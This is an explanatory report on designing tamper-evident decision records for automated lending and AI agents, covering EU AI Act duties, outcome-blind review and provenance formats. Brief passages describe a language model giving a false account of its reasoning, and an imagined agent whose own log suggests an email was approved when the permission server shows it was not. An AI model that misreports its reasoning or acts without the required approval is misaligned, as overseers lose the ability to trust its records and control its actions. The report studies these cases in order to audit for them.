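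But this history does not show whether the rule improves agencies' decisions, or whether its benefits outweigh the delays. Courts follow precedent, so a rule can last for decades without anyone testing its effects. Judges also see only the decisions that somebody challenges. The rule that lets appeals courts uphold a lower court's badly reasoned judgment is well established too, so age cannot show which approach works better. The accountability experiments described earlier did measure effects, but on investment choices and forecasts, not on the work of agencies.

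### Logging, monitoring and explanation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no comparable history. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring of individuals, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and monitor its operation. A log of inputs, outputs and model versions could help an investigator reconstruct a decision, but these provisions do not require the system to record a reason for it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace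 Gap* argues that such logs are also inadequate when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what.

Article 72 requires a system's provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This duty mainly concerns outcomes, so a credit-scoring company could follow a careful monitoring plan and still learn nothing about whether refused applicants would have repaid.

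Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes they have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right that CK relied on, it also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. As under the US rule on credit notices, a borrower who is approved and has no complaint has no right to reasons.

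In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed only one of these three duties.

| Duty | Concerned with | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logging | Both indirectly, since logs can provide evidence about either | Moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
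| Article 72, monitoring after sale | Mainly outcomes | Still 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86, explanation | Reasons | Still 2 August 2026 |

The unchanged dates follow from the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which keeps 2 August 2026 for every provision not listed separately. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, likewise says the general date still applies. The Omnibus also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, which the European Commission must publish by 2 September 2027.

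Articles 72 and 86 may have little effect yet. Both apply only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Another provision generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new dates unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, this would let a private lender in the EU introduce a credit model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation. Applicants whom the model refused without human involvement could still demand an explanation under the data protection law that CK used.

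## Record designs that keep reasons separate from outcomes

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs, but it doesn't specify how to stop people from rewriting the reasons for a decision once they know its outcome. One solution is to store the reasons and the outcome in separate entries, so that adding an outcome never involves editing the reasons.

### One refused loan, step by step

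Suppose that on 3 March a woman asks the lender for a $9,000 loan. A payroll service reports that she earns $3,100 a month, and a credit bureau reports debt payments of $1,430 a month, or 46% of her income. The model gives her an 84% chance of repaying. This is below the 90% threshold, so the lender refuses. The lender could keep its records as follows.

1. As it refuses the loan, the software writes a decision record. This contains both figures and their sources, the model version, the prediction, the threshold, the policy that allows automatic refusals, and the stated reason, which is that her debts are too high for her income.
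2. The software seals the record by computing its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Each record also includes the hash of the one before it, which links them in a chain. Every evening the lender sends the latest hash to an outside time-stamping service.
3. On 20 March the credit bureau reports that she had paid off a car loan on 25 February, so her debt payments were really $1,000 a month, or 32% of her income. The lender adds a correction entry linked to the decision record, which still shows the $1,430 that the model used.
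4. The lender runs the model again with the correct figure and writes a second decision record, whatever the result.
5. By then she has borrowed $9,000 elsewhere, and two years later a credit report shows that she repaid it. The lender stores this in an outcome entry linked to the first record. The software that writes outcome entries has no permission to change decision records.
6. A reviewer judges the refusal from the decision record and the correction before seeing the outcome entry.

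A lender that controls the whole chain could alter a record and recalculate every later hash, but the new chain would not match the hash that the outside service holds. Sending the service one hash a day takes fewer resources than sending one after every decision, but it gives the lender several hours in which to rewrite a record unnoticed.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out what hashes, outside timestamps and digital signatures can establish about a record. A matching hash supports the claim that the stored record is the one somebody sealed. An outside timestamp supports the claim that the record existed by a certain time, but not that anyone wrote it at that time. A digital signature shows whose key signed the record, but not whether the signer was honest. None of them shows that the reasons in the record are true.

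### Two dates for each fact

The correction entry needs both the date the debt fell (25 February) and the date the lender learned of it (20 March). Database designers call these "valid time" and "transaction time".

If the lender kept only the February date, an auditor reconstructing the refusal would think the lender knew about the lower debt on 3 March and ignored it. If it kept only the March date, the auditor would think the $1,430 figure was still correct on 3 March. With both dates, the auditor can see that the figure was wrong and that the lender did not yet know this.

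The auditor may still ask whether the lender should have known. *Designing a Reasoning Ledger Record*, an engineer's article about recording AI agents' decisions, recommends storing how the system obtained each piece of evidence. Without that information, the record would contain the same $1,430 whether the lender queried the bureau on the morning of 3 March or reused a report it had saved in January. In the first case, the bureau's data were out of date, while in the second the lender was probably at fault.

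The article also notes that if a policy changes and no part of the system detects the change, the record will be a consistent account of a decision made under the wrong policy. Something outside the record has to check periodically whether the policies and data it refers to are still current.

### Alternatives that the system rejected

A record that contains only the evidence supporting a decision can make almost any decision look reasonable. The lender's software might also have evaluated offering $6,000 or sending the application to a loan officer. If the record lists these options and why the software rejected them, a reviewer can check whether the policy ruled them out.

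In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposes a record called a "decision artifact" for systems that choose among several ways of carrying out a request. It lists the options, the policies that eliminated some of them, and the reasons for the final choice, so that an auditor can assess the decision independently of its outcome. In a test on decisions about cloud software, the decision artifact contained the answers to all six of Chernov's audit questions, while an ordinary log contained the answers to two. Chernov chose the questions, and the ordinary log has no place for alternatives, so the result mainly confirms that the new format records what he designed it to record.

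*Designing a Reasoning Ledger Record* suggests recording only the options that were an explicit part of the decision, not everything a model may have considered internally. It makes these entries optional for minor decisions but required when someone may later have to defend the decision.

### Reviewing the basis before the outcome

Storing the outcome separately lets the lender hide it from a reviewer. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome would probably not be enough, because Baron and Hershey found outcome bias even among people who thought outcomes should not count.

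The lender should also make a reviewer's rating final before she sees the outcome. Kneer and Skoczeń found that asking people for an estimate in advance did little to reduce hindsight bias once they learned what had happened. If the reviewer could revise her rating after seeing the outcome, she might be nearly as biased as one who had known it from the start.

The choice of files can reveal the outcome too. If the lender asks for reviews of only the 30 loans that defaulted, reviewers will soon guess that they all defaulted. To avoid this, the lender could mix in 30 of the 570 repaid loans, chosen at random.

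After the reviewer has rated the basis for a decision, the outcome can still be a useful clue to something the decision-maker knew but the reviewer does not. The lender could show her the outcome and ask whether it suggests that something is missing from the record. She would write her answer in a new entry and leave the first rating unchanged. The experiments on outcome bias support this procedure but don't show how much it would improve an audit of real loans.

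### From provenance graphs to records of reasoning

These designs build on older work on provenance. When Singh and colleagues proposed decision provenance in 2018, they distinguished two ways of collecting it. An application can report the events its programmers chose to record, which misses whatever they left out. Alternatively, the operating system can capture every flow of data, which misses less but can produce an enormous and confusing record. They suggested using the W3C's PROV standard so that different organisations could read each other's records.

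Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues worked with the UK's data protection regulator to apply PROV to an imaginary lender in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (2020). PROV links things, such as a credit report, to the activities that used or produced them and to the people or organisations responsible. In the example, an applicant wants $35,000 to consolidate debts, and the model estimates a 35% chance that the applicant will not repay. The software approves applications at 20% or below and rejects them above 50%, so this one goes to a loan officer. The model recommends approval, but the officer, whose decision the researchers simulated, refuses.

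The published PROV record shows where the credit history came from, when the model ran, which officer made the decision and which review policy applied. It doesn't give the officer's reason for disagreeing with the model. Huynh and colleagues also acknowledge that the record can show that data entered the model but not that they influenced its prediction. This kind of provenance therefore documents the evidence and authority behind a decision better than it documents how the decision was reached.

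Some formats published in 2026 also record the reasoning. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) defines fields for a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions that connect the two, any objections, the tests it failed and the verdict. Software may not save a memory or approve a plan until a TRACE record exists, and it can revise the record only by adding a new version. In an invented example about a flood rescue, a model confidently predicts that a plan will succeed, but other scores show that the prediction has little support. The verdict is to wait while a drone collects more information, and a new version of the record then leads to a different route. The paper does not report a performance test.

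TRACE does not separate reasons from outcomes quite as the loan example does. Its "outcome fields" hold the verdict on a claim, not what later happened in the world. When another system acts on a TRACE record, it adds its own decision to the record. The earlier versions stay intact, but a reviewer who opens the latest one may see what happened next. For a blind review, the lender would have to show the reviewer only the version that existed when the lender made its decision.

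*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) separates the record of an agent's activity from later interpretations of it. The software copies the agent's messages, commands and results from the session log. A second AI agent then groups these into a map that links each conclusion to its supporting evidence. The second agent may have misunderstood what the first one did, so reviewers who doubt the map can go back to the copied records.

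### Tests of MATRIX

In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) tested whether better records make a difference when the results are the same. His system, MATRIX, keeps an append-only log of policies, facts, tasks, proof of completion, and how these depend on each other. He calls work that passes through it "governed".

In one experiment, a language model had to choose the right action in five office scenarios, using a collection of policies, drafts and research notes. Each scenario ran three times with a governed workflow and three times with an ungoverned one. The model chose correctly in every run, but in six of the 15 ungoverned runs it cited documents that did not govern the decision. For example, it cited a research note with no authority when considering a proposal to use biometric data. It made no such errors in the governed runs.

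This is weaker evidence for the log than it may seem. The six errors came from only two scenarios, which produced the same mistakes every time. The governed workflow also used 36 model calls instead of 30 because an extra step checked which documents applied. Salas acknowledges that this step may account for some of the difference. A version that ran the check in every scenario cited an irrelevant document in two runs.

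In another experiment, both workflows received a claim that all six tasks for taking on a new supplier were complete, although the evidence for one was inadequate. The ungoverned workflow accepted the claim in all three runs. MATRIX rejected it, kept the failed attempt in the log and closed the case only after receiving valid evidence.

Salas then changed a privacy policy that affected one of the six tasks. The ungoverned workflow had no record of which tasks depended on the policy, so it repeated all six in each of three runs, for a total of 18. MATRIX repeated only the affected task, for a total of three. Both produced work that complied with the new policy. The reduction was sixfold because Salas chose a change that affected one task in six, but even someone who cares only about results could value avoiding the unnecessary work. A lender that discovers a faulty payroll feed could likewise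 reconsider only the decisions that used it.

MATRIX can also stop a decision if a required type of policy document is missing. On cases that Salas had written himself, this completeness rule blocked all 12 runs with a missing document and none of the 120 runs without one. He then tested the rule on 30 sets of documents that AI agents had prepared separately from it. Other agents judged 23 of these sets incomplete and seven complete, but the rule blocked all 30.

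A rule that blocked everything would have had the same result. After Salas adjusted the system, it still blocked 17 of 20 complete sets in another test. A lender that required a payslip in every decision record could have the same problem, because the software would block self-employed applicants whose tax returns were equally good evidence.

### Ten questions for a decision record

Brandes asks what a record needs to contain for a later reader to understand and challenge a decision. He distinguishes four properties that people can easily confuse:

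- **Conformance:** the record has the required form, with no empty fields or inconsistent dates.
- **Adequacy:** its answers are specific enough for a reader to use.
- **Fidelity:** what it says about the decision is true.
- **Merits:** the decision was right, meaning that the rule was appropriate, the decision-maker applied it correctly and the evidence was sufficient.

The record of the $9,000 refusal could have the first three properties even if the 90% threshold was unreasonable. Brandes calls a record "sufficient" if it is adequate and true, because such a record helps readers discover wrong decisions. None of the four properties depends on whether the applicant later repays a loan. Merits come closest to a sound basis for a decision.

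Brandes proposes ten questions that a record should answer. He applied them to 25 explanations published under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts. The table shows how the lender might answer each question and how many of the 25 explanations answered it fully.

| Question | The refused loan | Full answers out of 25 |
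|---|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | The applicant claimed that she qualified for $9,000. | 7 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | It was uncertain whether she would repay. | 0 |
| What material did the decision use? | The payroll figure and credit report, with their times | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | The lender's model, under a policy that allows automatic refusals | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Approve at 90% or above. Her prediction was 84%. | 7 |
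| What was the result, and what does it cover? | A refusal of this application only | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | That she would default, or that other lenders should refuse her | 0 |
| What must remain true for it to stand? | Her debt payments are $1,430 a month. | 1 |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, by running the same model version on the stored figures | 0 |
| How can someone challenge it? | Send evidence of an error to the lender's review team. | 0 |

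In 18 of the 25 explanations, or 24 under a stricter reading, the platform wrote nothing about why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in a field meant for the facts, so an automatic check for blank fields would have accepted it.

These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from 25 of the more than 4.7 billion explanations in the database. A language model graded the 25, and Brandes checked its grades. The notice that platforms send to users must by law explain how to complain, but the public database has no field for this information, so the zero for challenges doesn't mean that platforms failed to tell users.

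### What automatic checks can detect

Brandes also tested how many faults software could find in a decision record. He made three artificial records and 164 faulty versions of them, each with one defect. The validation built into his record format caught all 51 versions with a missing section but none of the other 113, which had problems such as empty answers or contradictory references. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank.

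Brandes wrote three more checks, and the four together caught all 164 defects. But he had designed both the defects and the checks, so this result doesn't show how many faults the checks would find in real records.

Two other artificial records passed every check, although one was false. Its original version described a disagreement among people labelling a product, and Brandes rewrote it to say that they had been unanimous. Only a comparison with a separate log of their votes could have exposed the change.

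The other record accurately described a wrong decision. A system had applied a rule about changes made after a clinical trial began to a change made before it began. The automatic checks missed this error, but a reader could find it by comparing the dates with the rule. A wrong decision can therefore be easier to discover than a false record, as long as the decision is recorded accurately.

One of the checks flags records written more than 24 hours after the decision, but it relies on the date in the record, which could also be false. An outside timestamp is better evidence. For the $9,000 loan, a timestamp from the evening of 3 March would show that the lender did not invent its reasons after learning that the woman had repaid another loan.

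### Sealed records with false reasons

The timestamp would not show that the reasons were true on 3 March. A language model can produce a false account of its reasoning as it makes a decision, and sealing that account would only preserve it. People may also trust a false reason more because the record has a valid seal.

Records kept by other parties can expose some false statements. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an imaginary firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in a chat window. But the server that issues permissions has no approval for that email, so the firm's claim is false under its own policy. The agent's log alone would have suggested that the claim was true, even if nobody had altered the log.

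In Zhao's example, the permission server's records for one hour are also missing. An auditor can't tell whether an email sent during that hour had approval, so Zhao classes it as "undecidable". This is better than concluding that the firm followed the policy because no evidence shows otherwise.

A log can also be incomplete although nobody has altered it. Brömme suggests measuring this as:

coverage = expected events that have a record / all expected events

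If the lender's website receives 1,000 applications but the log contains only 980 decisions, coverage is 98%. The lender has to take the total from the website, because using the number of log entries as the total would always give 100%.

Outside records are less help with a model's inner workings, because no other organisation observes them. A decision record helps here by letting someone repeat the decision with one input changed. The lender told the woman that her debts were too high. If the same version of the model still gives her an 84% chance when her debt payments are lowered from 46% to 32% of her income, her debts were probably not the main reason for the refusal. The lender can run this test years later, but only if it has kept the model as well as the record.

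### Records written to look good

People may also change what they record when they know someone will inspect it. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about records of algorithmic systems. They use "accountability capture" to mean both the way organisations rearrange their work to produce such records and the side effects of doing so. They found evidence that some employees resisted the new practices.

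According to Brandes's summary of the survey, most respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in favourable categories or falsified records. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. These accounts show that such behaviour happens, but not how common it is.

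Sealed records would make the bulk changes much harder to hide, because altered records would no longer match their hashes. Sealing would not stop someone from choosing a favourable category at the start. It might even encourage vague or defensive entries, since staff would know they could not correct an embarrassing one later without leaving a trace.

Forms that require many answers can also produce boilerplate. Brandes found that five sample records that came with his own format gave identical instructions for challenging a decision, even though they covered subjects as different as image publication and software approval. Software can flag wording repeated across records, but a person still has to judge whether the repetition matters. For instance, the same instructions might be adequate for every refused loan.

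### Costs and privacy

Detailed records take time to design and money to store. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, measured the work needed to generate explanations from provenance in two cases, credit cards and school places. Development took as little as two hours per sentence of explanation. This seems practical for a lender that can reuse each sentence in thousands of notices, but it may not be for an organisation that makes a few unusual decisions a year.

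The records can also create privacy risks. The file on the $9,000 loan contains a woman's salary and debts, and a complete log of staff activity could be used for surveillance. Singh and colleagues note that provenance records may be sensitive, and that organisations must decide how long to keep them and who may see them.

Append-only storage conflicts with EU data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. The lender could keep personal details in a separate store and put only their hashes in the permanent chain. If it later deleted the details, the chain would remain intact, but an auditor could no longer examine the evidence for that decision.

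These drawbacks are a reason to keep more detailed records for some decisions than for others. A refused mortgage may justify a full list of evidence and alternatives, while a short log is probably enough for a spam filter.

### Learning from outcomes without changing the reasons

The design prevents outcomes from altering the record of an earlier decision, but the lender can still use them to estimate how reliable its model is and to decide what to do next. Ignoring outcomes entirely would be a serious mistake, because the lender could not find out that its model was unreliable.

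Suppose that on 3 March the lender knows that 42 of 60 self-employed borrowers (70%) have repaid. By December another 40 loans to self-employed people have ended, 34 of them repaid, bringing the total to 76 of 100. The lender adds the new rate to its records with the December date and a link to the outcomes behind it. A decision made in December can use 76%, but records from March should still show 70%, because that was what the lender knew at the time.

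The lender can change its rules in the same way. If most randomly approved applicants with a predicted chance of repayment between 80% and 90% repay, it can lower the threshold and record those results as the reason. The woman who wanted $9,000 might qualify under the new rule, but her old record would still show that the lender refused her under a 90% threshold. Similarly, under the Chenery rule, a US agency can rely on new reasons only by making a new decision.

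Linked entries also help with retraining. If the lender retrained on the original file of the man who repaid with his aunt's money, the training data would pair his repayment with the stranger's payment history that the lender used to approve him. With a correction entry, the lender can retrain on his repayment and his real history of three defaults. The outcome then improves the training data, while the original record still shows that the lender approved him by mistake.
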